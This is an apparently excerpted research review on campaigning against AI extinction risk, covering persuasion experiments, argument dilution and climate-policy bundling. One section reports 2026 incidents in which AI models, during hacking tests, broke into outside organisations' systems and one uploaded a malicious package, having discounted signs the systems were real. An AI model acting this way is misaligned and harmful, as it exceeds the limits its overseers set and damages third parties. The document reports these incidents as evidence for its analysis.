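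Newcomers' estimates changed the most, and none fell. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people shut out any message about their own death, at least for people who choose to spend an evening hearing one. The audience was unusual, though. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and asked their questions again the same evening. They were also the two people on stage, so some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speakers wanted.

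The survey also had no question about action. Together with the headline experiments, the survey suggests that extinction arguments can raise people's estimate of the danger, but the American and British message tests suggest that other harms give people a stronger urge to act. A campaign could therefore persuade many people that AI may kill them and still struggle to get them to write to a legislator.

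### Whether concern about losing control has fallen

The forum post claims that concern about humans losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. It attributes the finding to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). If this were right, extinction campaigners would have lost almost half their audience while their warnings were spreading. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same survey among their evidence that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60 per cent.

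Seismic's own staff give the more credible account. The survey took place in June 2025, and a single survey cannot show a fall over two years. The figure of 67 per cent must come from an earlier poll, which the post doesn't identify. Far more people say they are concerned about a danger when asked about it directly than choose it from a list as one of their main concerns, so a change of question could produce a drop of that size without anyone changing their mind. The steady figure is only a rough summary of several polls, and the paper mentions other polls in which concern about AI harms declined. None of this shows that concern about losing control rose between 2023 and late 2025, when warnings of extinction were often in the news.

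The paper's claim that AI has low salience may already be out of date. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll in rich and emerging countries in which AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry as a source of concern. People's fears included job losses and loss of human control.

### The break-ins of 2026

Since these tests, AI systems have broken into the computers of real organisations. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models were told the setting was a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found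 no attempt to hide the activity, but judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

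These incidents count as a present harm because outsiders had their systems broken into. They also involved a brief, limited loss of control. Campaigners can now cite that as something that has already happened, though permanent loss of control is still a prediction.

On Trippenbach and colleagues' account of *The Day After*, the break-ins should help. Viewers in 1983 could imagine a nuclear war because they knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and the break-ins give people something real to picture when they hear about AI escaping control. The comparison is generous, because nobody died in the break-ins and most people have never seen a hacked server. Of the factors associated with action in the British trial, closeness in time clearly applies to the break-ins. They might also cause anger at companies that ran hacking tests with a live connection. They are less likely to arouse concern for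 others, because a company hacked by an AI attracts less sympathy than a grieving family.

People could also reasonably blame these incidents on ordinary carelessness, because engineers had asked the models to hack and had mistakenly connected them to the internet. They might then ask for better-sealed test environments. That would only partly satisfy someone worried about extinction, because companies could seal their tests and keep building more powerful systems.

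The break-ins offer campaigners an unusual link to extinction risk because the present harm and the feared one have the same cause, an AI system that pursues its task past the limits people meant to set. A group that links extinction to the water use of data centres has to explain how the two are related. The break-ins make it much easier to meet Gerhards and Rucht's condition that an audience must find the connection plausible. Repeating the American test with a message about the break-ins would show whether they make people readier to act. The extinction messages of October 2025 could not mention the break-ins, so their last place is weak evidence about how such a message would do now.

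## Whether a second argument strengthens or weakens a message

A campaigner who adds extinction risk to a speech about job losses may weaken the speech if listeners find the extinction argument less convincing. Psychologists have found that people often judge a message by something closer to the average of its arguments than their sum, so a mediocre argument makes a good one less effective. If people added up the arguments instead, mentioning extinction would do no harm, because listeners who fear it would get a second reason to support restraint and everyone else could ignore it.

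### Adding and averaging

In the adding model, each argument has its own effect on the listener, and these effects add up. A weak argument adds little, but it doesn't weaken the message as long as it supports the same conclusion.

The averaging model comes from the psychologist Norman Anderson. Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto (2010), in *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model*, give a version of his formula that amounts to this:

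R = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

R is the listener's response, sᵢ is how strong the listener finds argument i, and wᵢ is the weight the listener gives that argument. The sums also include the listener's initial attitude as an item with its own strength and weight.

Take a listener who starts out neutral, at 0, and give every item a weight of 1. An argument of strength 8 moves her to (0 + 8) / 2 = 4. She stops short of 8 because her earlier neutrality still counts for half. The effect of a second argument depends on its strength:

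| Strength of the second argument | Response to both |
|---|---|
| 6 | (0 + 8 + 6) / 3 = 4.67 |
| 4 | (0 + 8 + 4) / 3 = 4 |
| 3 | (0 + 8 + 3) / 3 = 3.67 |

All three would have helped in the adding model. In this model, a second argument helps only if it is stronger than the listener's current response, R. If the items so far have a total weight of W, a new argument of weight w and strength s changes the response by w(s − R) / (W + w), which is positive only when s is greater than R. The new argument can be weaker than the first and still help, as the argument of strength 6 does after the one of strength 8.

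### Different listeners

People disagree far more about extinction risk than about whether losing a job is bad, so the same speech can have opposite effects on two people in the same room. Suppose that everyone gives the argument about jobs a strength of 6 and that all weights are 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how the model works:

| Listener | Starting attitude | Strength of the extinction argument | Jobs alone | Jobs and extinction |
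|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, takes extinction seriously | 0 | 8 | 3 | 4.67 |
| Neutral, finds it far-fetched | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Neutral, thinks it is company hype | 0 | −4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Supports restraint, finds it far-fetched | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Opposes restraint, finds it far-fetched | −6 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

Oddly, in the last two rows, a weak argument slightly improves the opponent's response but noticeably lowers the supporter's, because the supporter's response is already high and most new arguments fall below it.

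In the model, linking also helps the extinction campaigner but hurts the trade unionist when they address the neutral listener who finds extinction far-fetched. Adding jobs to a speech about extinction raises this listener's response from 1 to 2.67, while adding extinction to a speech about jobs lowers it from 3 to 2.67. This difference may partly explain why groups worried about extinction are often keener on joint messages than their prospective partners.

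Both models treat the strength of each argument as fixed, which is probably wrong for arguments that support each other. If hearing about the break-ins of 2026 made escape from human control seem more likely to a sceptical listener, the strength of the extinction argument might rise from 2 to 5. Adding that argument to a speech about jobs would then raise the response from 3 to 3.67. This is the strongest case for linking under the averaging model, and it depends on the listener seeing a real connection between the two dangers.

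### Experiments on dilution

Much of the evidence for averaging comes from shopping. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) asked one group of Americans how much they would pay for an iPod with a cover, and asked another group about the same items plus a free song download. The average offers were $242 without the song and $177 with it. Only 42 people named a price and their answers varied widely, so the size of the gap is unreliable. In a second study, students offered $109 a night for a hotel that advertised a five-star pool, but $92 if it also advertised a three-star restaurant. In a small follow-up, offers did not fall when the added restaurant had five stars.

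Another of their studies is closer to the AI case because it concerned unpleasant things. Students rated the severity of penalties for littering on a seven-point scale. They gave a $750 fine an average of 5.83, but the same fine plus two hours of community service averaged 5.22, even though it was the heavier penalty. *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events* (Seta, Haire and Seta, 2008) reports a similar pattern in three experiments, in which people felt worse about one very bad event than about the same event together with a mildly bad one.

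Weaver and colleagues also asked people to design the offers and penalties. Of 29 government employees, 25 recommended the fine with community service, and 54 of 75 students playing the hotel's owner chose to advertise the restaurant. The researchers argue that someone putting a message together judges each item separately and keeps whatever is better than nothing, while the audience forms one overall impression. Campaigners drafting a leaflet are also putting a message together, so they may well misjudge its effect on readers.

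Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, found dilution in real public health and civic campaigns too, although reasons might be expected to combine differently from pools and restaurants. Whether smoking makes a car smell, for example, has no bearing on whether it causes lung cancer. They showed 34 smokers either ten official reasons to quit or only the two strongest. Those who read all ten were less inclined to quit (3.90 against 5.36 on a seven-point scale). Among 107 students, ten reasons to vote produced a weaker intention to vote than the best three did (5.54 against 6.25). With reasons to exercise, the shorter list did better only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

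These studies are small, and the long lists contained seven or eight weaker reasons, whereas a campaigner who links two dangers may add only one. People also don't always weigh arguments carefully. The same paper describes a 1984 experiment in which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three strong or nine weak arguments for a new university exam. Students who expected to take the exam the following year found the three strong arguments more persuasive. Those who thought it was ten years away found the nine weak ones more persuasive, apparently because they took the number of arguments as a sign of quality. Similarly, a long list of AI harms might impress people who think AI has little to do with them and put off those whose jobs are at stake.

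Dilution also appeared in much larger experiments on drug advertisements, which American rules require to list minor side effects alongside grave ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, suspected that the longer list made drugs sound safer, and ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In the first, 804 people heard a real antidepressant advertisement, either whole or without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the whole version rated the side effects as less severe, at 5.43 out of 7 against 5.62. They also remembered more of the grave side effects, so inattention doesn't explain the difference. Across the experiments, mentioning the minor side effects lowered perceived severity by 0.285 standard deviations, a small but consistent effect.

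In their last experiment, an invented sleeping drug with four grave side effects, including suicidal thoughts, scored 5.85 for severity. Adding headache and dry mouth lowered the score to 5.52, but printing the grave effects in large red type and the minor ones in ordinary black brought it back up to 5.84. A leaflet could similarly give extinction its own panel, away from the complaints about a data centre's noisy fans.

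In at least three of the experiments, the longer list changed how dangerous people judged the drug to be but had no direct effect on how attractive they found it, which was the measure closest to a decision. This kind of dilution also requires one danger to seem minor beside the other. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of existential and immediate AI risks about equally, so a message that combines extinction with mass unemployment may lose little of its force.

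Campaigners can miss this problem if they test drafts side by side. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, report four studies in which people averaged the items in a bundle when they judged it alone, but added them when they compared two bundles. A focus group that sees a short leaflet next to a longer one will therefore tend to prefer the longer one. Voters usually see only one, so a fair test would show each draft to different people.

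### Appeals that mix motives

A second argument can also weaken a message when both arguments are good. Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012), in *Mixed reasons, missed givings*, worked with an American university that was emailing graduates who had never donated. Some emails said that giving makes people feel good, some said that it makes a difference to students and staff, and some said both. Of the 460 people who opened an email with one reason, 30 donated (6.5 per cent). Of the 534 who opened an email with both, 16 did (3.0 per cent). The order of the reasons made no difference.

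The averaging model can't explain this result. If the weights stay fixed, adding the stronger of two helpful arguments to the weaker one always improves the response, so the pair can't do worse than the weaker argument alone. Something about the combination itself must have put people off.

A second experiment, with 159 students, suggests that mixing selfish and unselfish reasons mattered more than the number of reasons. Two reasons of the same kind did about as well as one, with an average intention to give of 4.51 on a seven-point scale. With one reason of each kind, the average fell to 3.80.

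The third experiment looked for the cause. Feiler and colleagues randomly assigned 88 students to four versions of an appeal for a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children:

| Appeal | Intention to give (1–7) | Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.52 | 2.97 |
| Benefit to the donor | 4.11 | 2.98 |
| Benefit to the children | 4.12 | 2.82 |
| Both | 3.36 | 3.52 |

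People who read both reasons were more aware that someone was trying to influence them and felt a stronger urge to resist. They were no more willing to give than people who had read no reason. With 22 people in each group, this is weak evidence for a chain of psychological causes. Feiler and colleagues did not test why the mixture makes people suspicious, but they guess that it looks like an attempt to please several audiences at once.

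That guess should worry campaigners who link extinction to present harms, because critics already doubted the motives behind extinction warnings in 2023. A group known for warning about superintelligence may look opportunistic if it suddenly starts campaigning about a town's water supply. The comparison with donations is loose, though. People think of giving as unselfish, so mentioning a personal benefit may seem out of place, but they expect appeals to self-interest in politics. Extinction and job losses also don't divide neatly into unselfish and selfish reasons, since extinction would kill the listener too and many people worry about other people's jobs.

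### Opposing arguments and fading effects

None of these experiments included opposing arguments. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested their effect in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), giving adults and students competing arguments about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other, and a weak argument could backfire when people heard it against a strong one.

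A linked message therefore gives opponents more claims to attack. An industry lobbyist can ignore the passage about children and reply only to the claim that everyone will die, or dispute only the unemployment figures. But a campaign with a single argument has no other to rely on if opponents find a good answer to it.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman showed people competing messages at different times. When days or weeks passed between messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought the matter through as they read were more likely to keep their first opinion.

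A weak argument is less likely to dilute a strong one once the strong one has faded from memory. In the worked example, an argument of strength 3 lowered the response from 4 to 3.67 when it followed an argument of strength 8. If the listener has forgotten the first argument and her response has returned to 0, the same weak argument raises it to 1.5. A campaign could therefore reduce the risk of dilution by presenting the two dangers in separate messages some weeks apart. But it would have to keep repeating them, and people who remembered both might still wonder what the group really wanted.

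### The added benefits of climate policy

Climate campaigners have promised for years that lower emissions will also bring jobs, cleaner air and closer communities. Two well-known studies of these added benefits seem to contradict each other.

Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2016), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Some believed that acting on climate change would bring economic and scientific development, or make people more caring. These beliefs predicted willingness to act about as well as the belief that climate change is important. The pattern was similar among people who doubted that climate change was real, which suggested a way to reach them without first convincing them that it is.

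Bernauer and McGrath (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two survey experiments with 1,664 people in total, they presented climate policy as a way to reduce climate risks, help the economy, build communities or improve health. The economic, community and health justifications produced no consistent or significant gain in support over the usual climate risk justification. Bernauer and McGrath concluded that keeping climate risk as the main argument seemed worthwhile.

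Both results can be correct, because the studies measured different things. Bain and colleagues recorded beliefs that people already held and how these correlated with action. Someone who wants climate action for other reasons may come to believe that it will also create jobs, so the belief could be a result of the support. Even if the belief does cause action, people may have formed it over many years, and a paragraph in a survey may not be enough to produce it in anyone else. People who expect the added benefits can therefore be readier to act even though telling people about those benefits once does little.

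The results may also depend on country, since the experiments used American participants, many of whom had probably settled their views on climate long before. The averaging formula treats a firm opinion as a starting attitude with a large weight, which a short text can't move far. Opinions about AI are newer, so the same kind of message might have more effect.

Neither study settles whether adding a second argument helps. Bernauer and McGrath tested replacing climate risk as the main justification, which for AI would mean talking about jobs instead of extinction. Bernauer thought climate communication would need to combine risk information with other justifications, but his experiments had not compared a combination with a single argument.

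### The experiment that AI campaigners need

The earlier AI studies did not test linking directly. A direct test could adapt the four-group design of the charity experiment, so that one group reads nothing, one reads about extinction, one about job losses and one about both. Every group would then answer the same question about a single demand, such as a pause on training more powerful systems. If the combined group also saw a second demand, researchers could not tell whether the added reason or the added demand had changed the result.

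The combined message would contain two arguments and the others only one, so a difference in their effects might come from length alone. To rule this out, the test would need two more groups, one reading two arguments about extinction and one reading two arguments about jobs. Half of the combined group should read about extinction first and half about jobs first. A seventh group could read a version that explains how the two dangers are connected, since that may work even if simply listing them does not.

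Before reading, participants would say where they stand on restraint and how seriously they take extinction. The averaging model predicts that adding extinction to the message about jobs will make it more persuasive to people who take extinction seriously and less persuasive to those who find it far-fetched. An average over everyone could hide both effects. Afterwards, the researchers would offer participants a real petition to sign and ask whether the message felt manipulative. The answers about manipulation would help distinguish dilution from the suspicion that Feiler and colleagues found. A second survey some weeks later, after half the participants had read an industry reply, would test whether the effects fade and whether they survive a competing message.

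A campaigner needs to know whether the combined message works better than the stronger of the two single ones. The statistical interaction, which is the gap between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects, can mislead on this question. In the worked example, arguments of strength 8 and 6 produce responses of 4 and 3 separately and 4.67 together. The interaction is negative because 4.67 is less than 7, but the combined message is still the best one to send because 4.67 is more than 4.

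Such a test would have to be large. About a quarter of the people in the British trial signed its petition. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 30 per cent, the test would need about 1,250 people in each of the seven groups, or nearly 9,000 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments. Checking for opposite effects among believers and sceptics would require even more people.

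## Climate: one demand with many reasons, or one package of many demands

Campaigners who join two concerns can ask for one measure that addresses both, or for a separate measure on each. In a hypothetical example, 100 voters are considering two AI bills. Bill A would pause the training of more powerful models, and bill B would tax companies that replace workers with AI. Thirty voters want only A, 24 want only B, 16 want both and 30 want neither. On its own, A has 46 supporters and B has 40.

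A shared demand could reach at most 30 + 24 + 16 = 70 voters, everyone who has at least one of the two concerns. It may reach fewer, because a measure that serves both concerns may be hard to find and some of the 70 may dislike it for other reasons.

A package makes voters accept both bills or neither. Its support depends on how the 54 people who want only one bill feel about the other:

| What the campaign proposes | Supporters out of 100 |
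|---|---|
| Bill A alone | 46 |
| Bill B alone | 40 |
| One measure that serves both concerns | up to 70 |
| Both bills, if all 54 reject the extra one | 16 |
| Both bills, if half of the 54 reject it | 43 |
| Both bills, if nobody minds it | 70 |

If a share m of the 54 reject the package, its support is 16 + 54(1 − m). The package has more support than bill A alone only when m is below 44 per cent, but more than bill B alone whenever m is below 56 per cent. If half of the 54 reject it, the package therefore helps the people campaigning for the tax and hurts those campaigning for the pause.

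The two groups may also differ in how strongly they object to each other's bill. Adding B to a campaign for A gains 24(1 − b) voters and loses 30a, where b is the share of B's voters who refuse A, and a is the share of A's voters who refuse B. If a is 20 per cent and b is 90 per cent, the campaign gains about two voters and loses six. Polls that show majorities for each bill separately provide little information about a or b, so campaigners need evidence on how people react to the two together.

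### Experiments with climate packages

Climate campaigners have argued about policy packages for years. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020). The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented policy packages whose contents vary at random. One package might combine clean energy with a job guarantee, while another might have no economic policy. Because the contents are random, researchers can estimate the effect of one item by comparing all the packages that contain it with all those that don't.

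Adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs to a climate package raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points, compared with packages that had no economic policy. Affordable housing and a higher minimum wage also raised support, particularly among people of colour. The gains came from Democrats, while Republican support did not change, according to the summary in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024).

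Marshall and colleagues ran their own experiment in 2021 and got a less encouraging result. They recruited 2,521 American adults, half of them liberal and half conservative, and split them at random into five groups. One group rated four climate policies on their own: a carbon tax with the money returned to taxpayers in monthly cheques, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a rule that 80 per cent of electricity be carbon-free by 2030. The other groups rated the same four policies, each joined to an extra one. On this scale, 0 means strong opposition and 1 means strong support:

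| Extra policy | Change in overall support | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The averages leave out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative. The redistribution group saw policies such as higher taxes on households earning over $400,000 or a public health insurance option. The social justice group saw either a commission to monitor how policies affect disadvantaged groups or a rule reserving a quarter of infrastructure contracts for firms owned by women or racial minorities.

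No package won more support than the climate policies alone. The package with a pause on regulations did worst, although the pause was meant to attract conservatives. Liberals' support fell by 0.12, conservatives' support hardly changed, and somewhat conservative people liked the package less than the climate policies alone. In the example of the 100 voters, the campaign would lose many of its own supporters and gain almost nobody. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to the part of a package they dislike than to the part they like.

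Political messages can have the same lopsided effect. In experiments with about 6,500 American adults, Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, added a stance on a moral or social issue to an argument about economic policy. Compared with the economic argument alone, the combined message lowered support for the policy by 13 to 20 percentage points among people who disagreed with the stance, and was no more persuasive to people who agreed with it.

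The two climate experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, economic additions did not reduce support among Republicans or conservatives, and the results differ only on whether the additions raised support among other people. This difference may come from the method. Bergquist and colleagues had people compare packages, but Marshall and colleagues showed each person one version of each policy, because the public usually considers only one or a few packages at a time. Weaver and Garcia found that people tend to add up the items when they compare bundles, so a conjoint experiment could make extra items look more attractive than they would in a real campaign, where voters face one bill.

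If the pattern carries over to AI, help for workers who lose their jobs would be a safer addition to a bill on extinction risk than a commission on racial bias in algorithms. Neither would necessarily bring in new supporters.

### The Green New Deal

The Green New Deal is the best-known climate package. The resolution introduced in the House of Representatives in 2019 called for renewable energy, efficient buildings and public transport, but also for living-wage jobs, stronger bargaining rights for workers and money for higher education.

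Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, had surveyed registered voters in November and December 2018, when 82 per cent had heard nothing about the plan. They surveyed voters again in late March and April 2019, after it had become national news. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* reports these levels of support among Republicans:

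| Group | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Republicans | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% |
| Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% |

Democratic support stayed within a few points of its December level, at 96 per cent among liberals and 88 per cent among moderates. By April, the Republicans who had heard most about the plan supported it least. Watching Fox News, a conservative channel, predicted opposition even after Gustafson and colleagues controlled for other explanations. They acknowledged that regular viewers may follow politics more closely and hear criticism from many places, so the channel may not explain all of the fall in Republican support.

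Republicans could have turned against the plan because of its contents or because they learned whose plan it was. The surveys can't separate the two, since voters learned both in the same four months. The December survey described clean electricity within ten years, better infrastructure, energy efficiency, research and job training, but left out the wider social programme. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) noted in January that the survey had not connected the idea with either party, and that Fox News and the *New York Post* were already attacking it and its most visible champion, the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

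A later experiment tested the effect of the name alone. McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, surveyed 1,203 people in the rural western United States in early 2021. One group rated an unnamed policy that would "reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs, and invest in infrastructure". Another group read the same description, but with the policy called the Green New Deal. The name lowered average support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Support fell by 0.93 points among Republicans, 0.56 among people with no party, and 0.29 among Democrats, though the drop among Democrats was small enough to be chance.

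So adding a name to a policy's description can make people like the policy less, perhaps for more than one reason. After two years of argument, some people will have connected "the Green New Deal" with Democrats, and others with parts of the plan that McConnell's description omitted. The name also accounts for only a small part of the difference between the parties. Democrats averaged 6.2 and Republicans 3.2 without it, compared with 6.0 and 2.4 with it.

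The Green New Deal probably did not fail because of its size alone. In *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal*, Benegal and Green (2024) varied the stated cost of real climate proposals from each party and found that people gave little weight to the cost and much more to their party loyalties.

A policy's contents are also hard to separate in principle from party signals, because people can guess which side a bill belongs to by reading it. Marshall and colleagues named no party or politician, yet conservatives became less supportive of climate policy when it came with social justice measures. An AI campaign that adds several demands from one party's programme would therefore send a party signal even if it avoided politicians.

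McConnell also tested whether describing local harms first would restore support. A third group read that climate change would leave less water for farmers, cause more wildfire damage and bring more heat waves to their own region, and then read about the Green New Deal by name. Their support was still 0.53 points below that of the group that saw no name. The difference between 0.53 and 0.64 could easily be chance. Americans had by then argued about climate along party lines for a decade, which makes this a harder case than AI, but the result suggests that talking about local harms won't restore support for a proposal once one party sees it as the other's.

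### The cap-and-trade bill

Ten years before the Green New Deal, American environmental groups tried to win over business instead of the left. They wanted a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total carbon emissions, lowers the limit over time and lets companies trade permits to emit. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) gives a detailed history of the attempt. Leading environmental organisations and company heads formed the U.S. Climate Action Partnership in 2007 and spent two years bargaining over targets and which polluters would get free permits. They published a blueprint in January 2009, expecting an agreement between such different interests to attract votes from both parties.

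In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to limit carbon emissions. It never passed the Senate, where it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up. Republicans who had once supported limits on carbon, including John McCain, had abandoned the effort.

Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, thought health reform passed and the climate bill failed mainly because health reformers were better organised. They had built a network that reached into states and congressional districts, while the climate coalition relied on private bargaining and television advertisements. When protesters from the conservative Tea Party movement confronted members of Congress in the summer of 2009, the climate bill had few organised supporters outside Washington to answer them. Environmentalists in Washington usually blamed the recession or President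 Obama's lack of effort, but Skocpol accepted neither explanation because Congress passed health reform in the same period, under the same president and in the same economy.

In Grist's *learning from the cap and trade debate*, she objected to a headline suggesting that environmentalists had killed their own bill. She said her report had identified Republican extremism as the problem that reformers had to face.

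The 2009 bill was a package of concessions to industries. It ran to over a thousand pages and gave ordinary families little obvious reason to support it. Skocpol preferred an approach called cap and dividend, in which the government sells the permits and shares most of the money equally among citizens. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced such a bill in the Senate in December 2009. It was 39 pages long and would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. Skocpol admitted that the bill had no movement behind it and no chance of passing at the time.

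Cap and dividend comes close to a shared demand. One person could support it to slow global warming and another for the dividend cheque, without either having to accept a separate measure for the other's sake. Skocpol thought unions, churches and pensioners' groups might join, although she expected some unions with members in coal and oil to side with their employers.

The carbon tax with monthly cheques had the lowest initial support of the four climate policies in the 2021 experiment, which is some evidence against Skocpol's optimism. She would probably have given that result little weight, because she thought Congress responds to organised people and can ignore opinions that nobody acts on. For the same reason, she thought environmental groups wasted money on polls and on testing phrases. Her criticism applies to most experiments on packages, which measure how people answer a survey. But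 she was comparing two campaigns that differed in many ways, as she acknowledged, so organisation may explain less of the outcome than she thought.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and its repeal

In 2022 the Democrats finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Act paid people and companies to use cleaner energy, through around $370 billion in tax credits and other support, but set no limit on carbon. It was the largest climate investment in American history, according to Black Belt News Network's *How will Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' impact US climate policy?*. The climate measures were part of a package that also dealt with health care and taxes.

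Some parts of it joined two concerns in a single measure. Many of the tax credits were larger for companies that paid the prevailing local wage and trained apprentices, so a union and an environmental group could both defend the same credit. The basic credit for clean road fuel, for example, was 20 cents a gallon, but a company that met the labour conditions received a dollar. Other bonuses went to projects that used American materials, or that were in poor areas or places that had depended on fossil fuels.

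Republicans cut the Act back heavily less than three years later. President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025, after the House approved it by 218 votes to 214, as reported by Krawczyk, in *Trump signs 'Big, Beautiful Bill,' spelling disaster for clean energy*. The changes to the tax credits appear in the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), a two-part briefing for Congress, and in BlueGreen Alliance's *What Survived?* (2025), a guide from a coalition of unions and environmental groups:

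| What the credit supports | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles bought after September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended it after 2025 |
| New wind and solar power | Ended it unless construction began by 4 July 2026 or the plant produces power before 2028 |
| Hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction forward by five years, to the end of 2027 |
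| Making clean energy parts | Kept it, with new restrictions |
| New nuclear, geothermal and storage projects | Kept it into the 2030s |
| Existing nuclear plants | Left it largely unchanged |
| Carbon capture | Kept it, and raised the rate for reused carbon |
| Clean fuels | Extended it by two years, to the end of 2029, but cut the top rate for aviation fuel |

American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* estimates that the credits the law ended or phased out were worth about $543 billion over ten years. Some of the remaining credits also shrank. Congressional Research Service figures suggest that the manufacturing credit will cost the government about half as much as before, although BlueGreen Alliance describes it as largely unchanged. Congress also took back unspent grants for reducing pollution in disadvantaged communities.

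The labour and community bonuses all survived on paper, but the wage bonus for wind and solar farms will disappear when their credits end. Tying labour provisions to climate policy gave unions a reason to defend clean energy, but it also made the unions' gains depend on the climate credits.

The repeal counts against the idea that a law will last if it benefits enough people. The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025) is about Republicans who had signed a statement in favour of the clean energy credits. Only two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, voted against the bill in the House. If two more had done so, the bill would have failed on a tie.

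The New Republic attributes this to fear of Trump. Another reason may be that the repeal was itself part of a package. The 2025 bill also contained the party's tax and health policies, so a Republican who wanted to keep the credits had to vote against those policies too. Nobody knows whether a separate repeal bill would have passed. Packages can get legislators to vote for things they dislike, and a law's opponents can use them as easily as its supporters can.

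The kind of benefit may also have mattered. Skocpol argued that the most durable reforms create their own defenders, as Social Security did by paying pensions to older people who then voted to protect it. An annual climate dividend might have done the same, but many of the Act's benefits came only once. About 488,000 people claimed the credit for a new electric car in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, and once paid, they had little to lose from repeal. Three years was also a short time for new factories to open and hire workers who would defend them.

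There is no climate-only version of the Act to compare it with, so we can't tell from the repeal whether the other measures weakened the Act or helped parts of it survive. Industries with supporters in both parties probably helped protect the credits that survived best, which were for nuclear power, carbon capture and farm-based fuels. Campaigners for AI restraint would find that hard to copy. A limit on training AI models pays nobody, so its defenders would mostly have to be people who still feared what it was meant to prevent.

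### The Sierra Club

A campaigning organisation can also take on too much without putting any of it into a bill. In November 2025, The New York Times' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* reported that one of America's oldest environmental groups had given up its single focus on climate change for a broader agenda, and that the internal conflict that followed had weakened it. The decline fits what people who warn of mission dilution expect. The club had lost 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, had laid off staff three times since 2022, and faced a projected deficit of $40 million.

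The club's executive director answered within days. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, disputed most of the numbers:

| Subject | The New York Times | The club's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Members and supporters | Down 60% from four million, which leaves about 1.6 million | 3.38 million, including active email lists; the club has changed how it counts |
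| Money | Falling, with a large deficit | $20 million more raised in 2024 than in 2017; 2019 was a peak because of a special fundraising campaign |
| Political spending in 2024 | No political donations | $1.5 million |
| Staff working on equity | 108 | Never that many working only on equity |

Both sides chose a convenient starting year. Counting from 2019 makes the decline in money look worse, because that year's accounts include the full value of gifts meant to last several years. Counting from 2017 hides the decline since the peak, and prices rose by more than a quarter between 2017 and 2024, so a gain of $20 million could be a loss in real terms. The membership figures are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of people in both years. In his letter, Blackford does not deny the layoffs and refers to "some difficult years".

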